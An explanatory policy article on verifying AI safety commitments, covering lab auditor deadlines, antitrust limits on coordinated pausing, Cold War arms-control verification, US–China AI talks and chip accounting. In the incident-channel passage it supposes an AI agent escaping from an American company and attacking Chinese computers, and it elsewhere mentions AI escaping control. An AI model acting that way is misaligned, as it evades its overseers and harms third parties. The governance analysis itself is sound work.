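Anthropic's competitors have promised something less demanding. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord set no dates, but Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed deadlines with a government task force in December.

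By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

OpenAI and the others have promised an auditor, but the auditor need not have lasting access or see training in progress. An auditor could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and reading documents that the company selects. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

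A slow audit may be of little use. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if an auditor took a year to report on a model, its successors could by then handle tasks eight times as long. METR's six people at Anthropic also have to keep up with a company that now uses AI for much of its programming. More access alone will not solve this. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, EconoTimes reported.

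The deadlines also omit the parts of coordinated pausing that connect one company to another. Each company hires an auditor and sets its own internal standards, but none of the published commitments requires the auditor to tell competitors about a failed test, or anyone to pause. Six auditors using six different sets of standards could all report compliance without giving the companies much reason to trust one another.

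An industry body could coordinate pauses between companies. In 2023 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Alaga and Schuett suggested that it make coordinated pausing a condition of membership. A member whose model failed a test would notify the forum, and the other members would have to pause when the forum told them to. The forum would not need to run the tests itself, but it would need common standards for what counts as a failure. It would also be asking competitors to halt work jointly.

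### Why US law may forbid a joint pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause has the form of an output limit, because competitors agree not to develop or release products.

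The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. The table sets Felstead's assessments beside the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

| Version | Who tells the other companies | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Test results are public | Each company for itself | Little, because the companies have no agreement |
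| Pausing agreement | The company whose model failed | The companies together | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| Pausing required by law | The regulator | The regulator | Largely disappears |

Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they are not antitrust experts, expected that companies could avoid the antitrust problem by each signing a separate contract with a third party. Felstead is less sure. Under such contracts, company B may never have spoken to company A, but it has still promised to stop work when A's model fails, and it made that promise because A made the same one.

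Felstead also observes that the features that make a pause effective would also prove an illegal agreement. The contract records what each company promised. The auditor's notices show when the promise took effect, the monitoring logs show that companies kept it, and the penalties show that they considered it binding. A company could leave less evidence by relying on vague understandings, but its rivals would then have no way to check whether it was holding back, because verification requires a precise claim and a record to test it against.

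Even a court that applied the rule of reason might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Companies would be making a similar argument if they defended a joint pause on the grounds that competition in AI is dangerous.

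The companies could reply that a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from them, and Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more lenient. A company's lawyers still have to consider what happens if the court is not lenient. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to. Felstead argues that the prospect of years in court can discourage cooperation that might turn out to be legal.

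Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, less than three months after Felstead's article on pausing. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They say most of the alleged coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published the essay and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with its proposals.

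Felstead considers an agreement the key element of a section 1 case, and public support for an essay is weaker evidence of one than a signed contract. Amodei had also presented Anthropic's evaluators as a unilateral step. If the companies signed contracts with a mutual auditor, later plaintiffs would have much stronger evidence. As of 19 September, the case had only just begun. The plaintiffs had proposed to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and the four companies had not responded to requests for comment.

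### Whether to make an exception

Amodei anticipated the legal problem and asked the US government to mediate between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but replied that companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law to start giving each other confidence. Both positions are reasonable, because a company can admit evaluators and publish their findings without consulting its competitors, but a binding promise to pause alongside them requires an agreement.

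Felstead describes several ways the law could allow such an agreement. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for AI could cover the notice that a model has failed a test, but probably not the pause that follows. To protect the pause, Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. That law puts qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would lift that exclusion for restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, through a process that is transparent, temporary and open to review.

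Federal agencies could act sooner than Congress. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and have since opened an inquiry into what guidance to give. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. Companies could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Neither step would stop a state attorney general or a group of subscribers from suing.

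The federal officials may be sympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, a vice-chair of the task force that negotiated the accord's deadlines, was an FTC commissioner in 2024 and voted against withdrawing the guidelines. But President Trump has rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". A law requiring companies to pause would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with competitors. Felstead sees no sign that Congress is about to pass one.

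The case against an exemption is that companies would profit from a joint slowdown even if it made nobody safer. They could spend less on developing new models while still charging for existing ones, and the leading company could keep its lead. Amodei's essay recommends coordinated pacing partly because it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between these companies control its safety. The plaintiffs object to companies settling the matter among themselves, but not to companies asking the government for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.

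Felstead accepts part of this criticism and opposes any general exemption, because the AI industry is already concentrated and companies could pass off ordinary collusion as safety work. Alaga and Schuett likewise worry that a leading company might trigger a pause dishonestly to delay its competitors. An outside auditor who decides when a pause starts and ends would make that harder.

The scope of the pause also matters. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, companies restrict access to models already in use if they resemble the one that failed, so a pause costs them revenue. A pause on new training alone would let them keep selling their current products with less competition. Many proposals take this milder form because customers would be unlikely to accept losing services they rely on, but a cartel would choose it too. An exemption for this kind of pause would therefore need stronger safeguards,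 such as a fixed end date and a public authority that can refuse to extend it.

Even a well-drafted American exemption would leave gaps. The European Union has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition, in Article 101 of its founding treaty, so companies that sell in Europe would need to satisfy its authorities too. The exemption would also permit a developer in China to join a pause without giving it any reason to do so.

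## Agreements between governments: security, secrecy and the US-China case

Chinese developers would have a reason to pause if their government ordered them to, but Beijing is unlikely to give that order while American companies keep going. The US government has the same worry about China. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* recounts an interview in which Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, because China might carry on.

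Promises between governments are harder to rely on than promises between companies, because no court can make the United States or China pay damages or open a building. A government can also help its companies cheat by declaring a data centre a military secret, supplying false customs records, or telling its regulator to ignore violations. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other enforces the rules honestly at home. They warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may become obstacles before technical ones do.

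Mistakes about whether a rival is complying are more dangerous for governments than for companies. A company that wrongly believes its rival has paused may lose customers, but a government may face a military advantage it cannot match. A government that wrongly believes its rival is cheating may restart a race or even attack. Letting each side inspect the other's facilities could help prevent both mistakes, but a rival government's inspectors may also be spies.

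### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both sides would save money, mainly because monitoring can expose a state's weaknesses to its rival. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to make detection likely enough to deter secret arming, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would gain by breaking the deal and exploiting its rival's weaknesses. There is therefore a minimum amount of openness that an agreement needs and a maximum that it can survive. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, the two states cannot make a deal, even if both want one.

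Suppose cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 60 percent (the numbers here are invented). If satellites and spies already provide a 70 percent chance, inspections are unnecessary. If they provide only 30 percent, inspections have to raise the chance to 60 percent, and the agreement depends on what else the inspectors would learn. If inspectors would learn more than the inspected government could accept by the time the chance reached 50 percent, the governments could not reach an agreement.

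Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three periods of history. The table shows the cases most relevant to AI.

| Case | Could rivals detect cheating without inspections? | What inspections would have exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships between the world wars | Yes, because shipyards took years to build them, usually in the open | Nothing, since nobody needed inspections | Naval treaties without inspections |
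| Military aircraft in the same period | No, because civilian factories could switch to bombers | Britain's low stocks and weak defences | No agreement |
| Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War | No, because Iraq had already hidden a nuclear programme | How Saddam Hussein's guards protected him | Iraq obstructed inspectors, and war followed in 2003 |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No, because mobile launchers could evade satellites | Soviet missile designs, American stealth technology | Talks failed |
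| The same missiles, 1985–87 | No | Much less, because negotiators had redesigned the inspections | INF Treaty |

Iraq had ended its banned weapons programmes but still kept UN inspectors out of certain buildings. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so to protect Saddam Hussein. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Iraq had reason to fear that inspections would endanger him, since the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials wrongly took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, an inference that nuclear inspectors are also entitled to draw.

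The same confusion could easily arise over AI. If a government turns inspectors away from a data centre, outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone whether it is hiding a banned training run or using some of the chips to plan military operations or break codes.

Aircraft are the closest historical parallel. In the 1920s and 1930s, governments could not tell where the civilian aircraft industry ended and the military one began, and AI chips have the same ambiguity. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies two properties that make such technologies hard to control, and AI has both. The first is that military and civilian versions look alike, so inspectors have to look closely. The second is that the technology is widespread in the economy and the armed forces, so a close inspection also reveals much that inspectors are not there to check.

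Governments can avoid part of this difficulty by restricting an activity regardless of its purpose. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could have made violations easy to spot by banning all motor vehicles, civilian and military, but at an enormous cost to their economies. A cap on all training above a threshold applies the same idea at a lower economic cost. Inspectors don't need to know whether a large model is for medicine or war, though they still have to distinguish training from inference.

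### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It did not come into force until 1990, mainly because the two countries disagreed about how to verify it. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that successive American presidents doubted whether instruments outside the Soviet Union could show that a test had stayed under the limit.

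The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions up close with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians run a cable down a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. How fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. This method would put American technicians at the Soviet test site.

In December 1987, the US and Soviet governments agreed to test their verification methods together. This Joint Verification Experiment was to consist of one explosion at each country's test site, measured with the techniques each side had proposed (Reagan Library, 1988). The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Central Asia, in September. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* records that the US Air Force loaded 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of CORRTEX equipment for the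 trip. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reports that the Soviets also let the Americans bring their own drilling rig and drill the measuring hole to US standards.

Even this limited access carried a risk. Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever* describes Siegfried Hecker, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, waiting in the Nevada control room with seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists. Hecker worried that a fizzled bomb would damage the credibility of the American deterrent.

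The experiment worked, and the treaty came into force in December 1990, three years after the two sides had agreed to try the experiment. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the chance to talk to American physicists had mattered more than the monitoring procedures. Other participants remembered the experiment as the start of real trust. But relations had been improving since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and the experiment was partly a result of that improvement. It would be a mistake to expect a similar experiment to create the same goodwill between governments whose relations are getting worse.

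### Watching the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of land-based missiles. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but these were on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of any site connected with missiles.

The Soviet Union refused the American proposal because it believed the Americans wanted to learn the strengths and weaknesses of its other weapons. American officials then began to consider what it would mean to have Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, the officials concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, and the CIA recommended doing without inspections.

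In the second round the United States asked for much less. Its inspectors would have regular access to only one missile factory, at Votkinsk, where they would check what came out, an arrangement called portal monitoring. The factory still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one, so inspectors needed a way to tell them apart without studying the permitted missile. The United States solved this with a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Magna, Utah.

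Both sides knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged that the checks were good enough and that tighter ones would expose too much. This trade-off had become milder partly because of a better sensor and partly because Soviet leaders had become less worried about inspection. They had decided that their generals were resisting it mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Exposing these might be embarrassing but would hardly affect the balance of power.

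The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied.

### What carries over to AI

The INF sensor's narrow scope is also well suited to AI verification. Inspectors could use it to answer one question without learning the factory's other secrets, which is what Amodo means by structured transparency. An equivalent device for AI would report whether a cluster is doing inference or training without recording any customer's questions.

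Governments could also copy the Joint Verification Experiment. Each could attach its instruments to a test cluster in the other's territory, watch both sides run agreed workloads, and compare the readings with what the chips actually did. This would be far easier to arrange than a nuclear explosion. But the hosts in 1988 were trying to help their guests measure accurately. A trial with a cooperative host can show that an instrument is accurate, but the designers would also need to test it against people trying to fool it.

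Portal monitoring carries over less well to AI, because a guard who can stop a missile may miss a portable drive full of model weights. Inspectors at a data centre's door could count chips going in and out, but they could not be sure that no model had left.

Espionage is also a greater risk with AI because models can be copied. An inspector at Votkinsk might have learned something about a missile's design but could not have taken a working missile. An inspector with access to model weights could steal the finished product, and one who only overheard a good training method could remember it and report it. The proposal for whole-lab inspection, which would give foreign inspectors broad access to AI companies, has to address this risk.

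Another difference is ownership. The Soviet government owned its missile factories, so it could decide by itself to let inspectors in. AI data centres belong mostly to companies that have customers in many countries and contracts promising confidentiality. A government that agrees to admit inspectors must first overcome its own companies' objections and perhaps change its laws.

The two countries would also be unequally exposed. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States favoured inspections during the Cold War partly because outsiders could already learn so much about its open society, while the more closed Soviet Union resisted them. American AI companies announce data centres to investors and argue about them with local residents. The Chinese government has more control over what outsiders hear, so Washington would probably ask for more inspection than Beijing would.

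An agreement might exempt the most sensitive sites from inspection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have identified targets for a future attack. Coe and Vaynman defend this choice, arguing that an imperfect deal may be the only kind both sides can accept. An AI agreement could similarly exempt military data centres. It would then need a firm limit on how many chips they contain, or they would become the obvious place to train a banned model.

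Negotiators could also use a neutral inspectorate, as nuclear agreements use the IAEA. In theory this removes the trade-off between verification and secrecy, because the inspectorate sees everything and tells each side only whether the other is complying. But both sides have to believe that the inspectors will report a violation and that none of them is a spy. A suspicious government can cite the CIA's activities in Iraq as a precedent for spying through inspections.

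Better monitoring technology does not automatically help, because a sensor that collects more information for checking an agreement may also collect more for planning an attack, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out. Its value depends on whether engineers can make it better for checking agreements without making it more useful for planning attacks. If Harack and colleagues are right that many kinds of AI agreement need no speculative technology, the harder question may be which secrets each government is willing to risk.

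### Instruments both sides could trust

On 24 November 2026, twelve researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tries to work through these problems. The paper examines what past cooperation between the two countries suggests about the possibilities and limits of checking AI commitments. It presents verification as a way to widen the range of shared risks on which the two governments can cooperate. Like other work, it starts by turning broad goals into concrete claims.

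They then discuss three approaches to checking those claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Embedded evaluators seem a natural example of oversight. A proof-based method might use cryptography to show that a particular computation took place, and an infrastructure-based one might use equipment in the data centre, such as a network tap.

Shih and colleagues regard human inspection, cryptographic proofs and monitoring equipment as complementary, which makes sense because they have different weaknesses. A human inspector may notice something nobody thought to measure, but may also be spying. A cryptographic proof can keep the model secret, but it covers only the computations that the prover chooses to submit. Equipment can monitor continuously, but both sides have to trust whoever built it.

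Some Chinese experts find the second approach attractive. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that developers should not be the only ones who hold the records of what their models did. Dong says cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true of small computations, but proving a full frontier training run this way is a much bigger task.

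The paper also offers advice on research that both countries could trust. Beijing would suspect that a monitoring device designed only by American engineers had a hidden channel for stealing secrets, while Washington would suspect that one designed only by Chinese engineers could be secretly switched off. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each brought their own equipment to measure nuclear tests and compared results. For AI, the United States and China might design a device together, or let each side take apart randomly chosen copies.

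Joint research has its own risks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered whether it could advance dangerous capabilities, leak sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to do harm. They found that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable subjects for joint work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that the countries exchange methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens. This could be very useful, but such tests can reveal dangerous knowledge, so they seem harder to start with.

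Shih and colleagues describe mechanisms of varying maturity and call for more research and testing involving officials and companies. They do not claim that the tools are ready, and neither government has endorsed the paper. The paper is valuable partly because Chinese and American researchers have agreed on a common vocabulary before their governments have agreed on any rules.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

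The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk, but they have not agreed on any limit that an inspector could check. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). The principle was welcome, but neither side can observe the other's nuclear command to check compliance.

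Official talks on AI safety then stopped for two years, according to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result, but the United States did not at first issue a matching statement (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*).

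Before the leaders met again in September, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping deal to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the worst dangers. The Center for American Progress wanted the presidents to discuss pacing and issue a joint statement on it. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Washington had announced a dialogue between the governments and a channel for AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

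An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, the US government could use the channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack. But each government decides what to report, so the other has to trust its account. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a fuller arrangement, with a coordinating group, technical and industry specialists, and a joint review after each incident. These reviews would give both sides some practice examining evidence together.

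Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and accounts of the meeting differ. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not say what these were. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in a December column, *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, describing an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

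The leaders may have agreed on more than they published. But a short written text would be more useful than friendlier talks, because if the two governments describe a commitment differently within days of making it, they will find it hard to say later whether either has broken it.

### Whether China would accept second place

If every country paused AI development at once, the United States would keep its lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) and his co-author Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", using trade pressure to hold back China's progress, so that Beijing prefers a mutual deal. Goldstein and Salib (2025) had earlier argued for collaboration in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, after a Chinese company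 matched recent American models.

China may reject second place if it thinks it can catch up by racing, but second place looks better if refusing it would bring trade restrictions that leave China further behind. But this threat also risks confirming Beijing's suspicions. Thorbecke, who wants AI safety talks kept apart from the wider economic contest, reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain the country. Inspectors sent under threat of trade restrictions would look even more like part of such an attempt.

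Threats may also fail because Beijing is in no hurry. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) contends that China is concentrating on its long-term strength rather than seeking breakthroughs with Trump. Cold War examples may not persuade Chinese officials either. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor to Beijing recalls describing how Washington and Moscow slowly built up nuclear coordination, to which a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

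A great power has accepted unequal terms before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to a smaller battleship fleet than Britain or the United States. The limits restrained construction until the mid-1930s, when Japan abandoned them after political changes at home. A deal that China resented might similarly last for some years, which could be valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safer. The deal would need good monitoring towards the end.

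*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that governments agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, instead of negotiating how fast AI should move. They would slow down specified work when the signs appeared. No rule would keep either country in second place, but the leader would probably reach the warning signs first, so the United States might have to slow down while China caught up. The Chinese government would therefore find the proposal easier to accept than the US government would.

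Wagman thinks such a pact could work without trust because neither government benefits if AI escapes control, and each will comply if cheating is easy enough to detect and the consequences are serious enough. Formal models of deterrence are meant to specify both thresholds. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also believes that the two countries can reduce shared risks without broad trust, a view that China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported. But Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with regular exchanges of information and setting red lines only after these have restored a minimum of trust.

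Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that arms control is hopeless because the United States wants stability while China and Russia want to overturn the existing order. This is a serious objection to a deal that would freeze America's lead, but a weaker one to a deal to prevent a loss of control, since losing control of AI would not help China overturn that order. War on the Rocks cites a historical record of rivals making arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

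Wagman is probably right that governments can check missiles or chips without trusting each other. But they need some confidence that the other side wants the agreement to survive, because the evidence will sometimes be ambiguous. If a sensor fails in a Chinese data centre, the US government has to decide whether to ask for a repair or to restart its own training runs. Exchanges between engineers could help with that decision, and they could begin while politicians are still arguing about which country will lead.

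## Counting AI chips and finding undeclared data centres

The United States or China could obey every rule at its declared data centres and still break an agreement at an undeclared one. To rule that out, verifiers can work out how many chips should exist and ask where the missing ones are, or they can search for hidden data centres directly.

### Balancing the books

Chip accounting works like a stocktake in a shop. For the whole world, the sum is:

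chips made − chips destroyed or retired = chips in declared facilities

Any difference between the two sides is a number of chips that someone has to explain. To run the same check on one country, a treaty body would go through roughly these steps:

1. The country declares every AI chip it holds on an agreed date, with its type, serial number and location.
2. Inspectors at the country's chip factories count the new chips that leave, and customs records supply the imports and exports.
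3. When an owner retires a chip, an inspector watches its destruction and strikes it off the list.
4. Inspectors count the chips in declared facilities and compare the result with the total that the records predict.

Suppose a country starts with 1,000,000 chips. Over a year its factories make 300,000, it imports 200,000, it exports 50,000, and inspectors watch 30,000 being destroyed. Its declared facilities should then hold 1,420,000. If inspectors find only 1,400,000, the country has to explain 20,000 missing chips. They may be in a warehouse, or a clerk may have entered a shipment twice. But if they are H100s in a hidden data centre, they could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half.

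A country's opening declaration of its AI chips is the weakest entry in the count, because the country writes it alone. Verifiers can test it against chip makers' sales records from earlier years, when buyers had less reason to hide purchases from future inspectors. Scrapped chips are another weak point, since an owner could report working chips as broken and keep them.

### Where inspectors can count new chips

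Inspectors could count new chips at TSMC, which makes nearly all advanced ones, and at a few other suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins a chip's logic, which does the arithmetic, to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

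Inspectors can check the counts from these companies against one another. For example, each model of chip needs a fixed number of memory stacks. If the memory makers have sold enough stacks for five million chips but the packaging plants report only four million, inspectors can investigate the discrepancy.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility, with a presumption against any transfer outside the system. They also adopt a provision from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requiring any factory that inspectors cannot track to stop production. Because there are so few factories, governments could halt all production if tracking failed.

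Inspectors in Taiwan would miss part of China's supply, because China also makes its own AI chips. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power by the end of 2025, at least on paper. China would therefore have to admit inspectors to its chip factories, which it may regard as more sensitive than its data centres.

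A secret chip factory is a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly. That could change if simpler chips become enough for dangerous training, but they expect that even then a factory would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

### What the public figures show

Koopmanschap and Barten applied the balance to Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them, leaving 4.5 million untraced. About 1.12 million of these belonged to Chinese customers whom Epoch had not yet separated by company, and the other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace many of these, and that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. They treat that remainder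 as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

These figures seem to be in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch credited Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which gives the same 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips to this unit by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. A verifier needs this unit to judge how large a run someone could carry out, but inspectors checking serial numbers need the number of physical chips.

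A million H100-equivalents is only 5 percent of the total, but at 40 percent of peak speed, as in the earlier example, they would together reach 10^24 FLOP in about 42 minutes and 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. If one owner held them all in one place, that owner could reach even the most permissive limit in the published proposals in a month. However, the untraced chips are much more likely to belong to many owners who don't publicise their purchases.

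Part of any gap arises because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only about 16 million were running, assuming installation takes three months. The 4 million difference is nearly as large as the total that remains untraced. A treaty's chip accounts would need a separate entry for chips that have been delivered but not yet installed.

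Chips can stay in storage for some time. *Where Are the Chips Now?*, by the commentator Crawford (2026), cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China. Beijing had let some in but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so this stockpile alone has more than half the computing power that Epoch attributed to China at the end of 2025. Stored chips use no power and give off no heat, so satellites and electricity records would not reveal them, but an accounting system might.

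Epoch's ownership figures also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch cites a very uncertain estimate that smugglers sent more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2024. Trade records offer another way to look for smuggled chips, because the exporting and importing countries both record the same shipment. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 80,000 chips. This comparison applies the balance method to public data, but it can't show which building any smuggled chips went to.

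Newer figures make the Chinese total less certain. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page updated in November 2026, uses customs and production records and finds that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. Epoch AI's earlier ownership study had put the Chinese share at just over 5 percent. That study assigns chips to the companies that own them, while *AI chips* assigns them to the country where they arrive. Still, the gap of about 5 percentage points equals about a million H100-equivalents when applied to the end-2025 total, which is about as large as Koopmanschap and Barten's whole unexplained remainder.

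China's share also depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, an article for a Taiwanese news site, 何 (2026) reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips, but most of them are less powerful models.

The totals go out of date quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's stock has grown at the same rate, it reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. Outside estimates like these are useful for catching a very large lie, but a treaty would need the companies' own records.

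### Registers and serial numbers

A chip register would put those records in a form that inspectors can check. It would list each chip's serial number, owner, location and status (running, in storage or retired). Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose an operator has secretly removed 1,000 of the 100,000 chips registered at a data centre, or 1 percent. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random from the register and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 300 are present is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

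An operator might borrow chips from another site before an inspection. Inspectors could prevent this by checking several sites on the same day. The operator might also copy serial numbers onto other hardware, so inspectors would do better to read each chip's identity electronically than to trust a label.

A register check can show that a chip is missing, but the building may also contain chips that were never registered. Baker and colleagues suggest security cameras to catch anyone removing chips or tampering with equipment. They also suggest comparing the building with its declared design, as the IAEA does, which could reveal a hidden room of chips.

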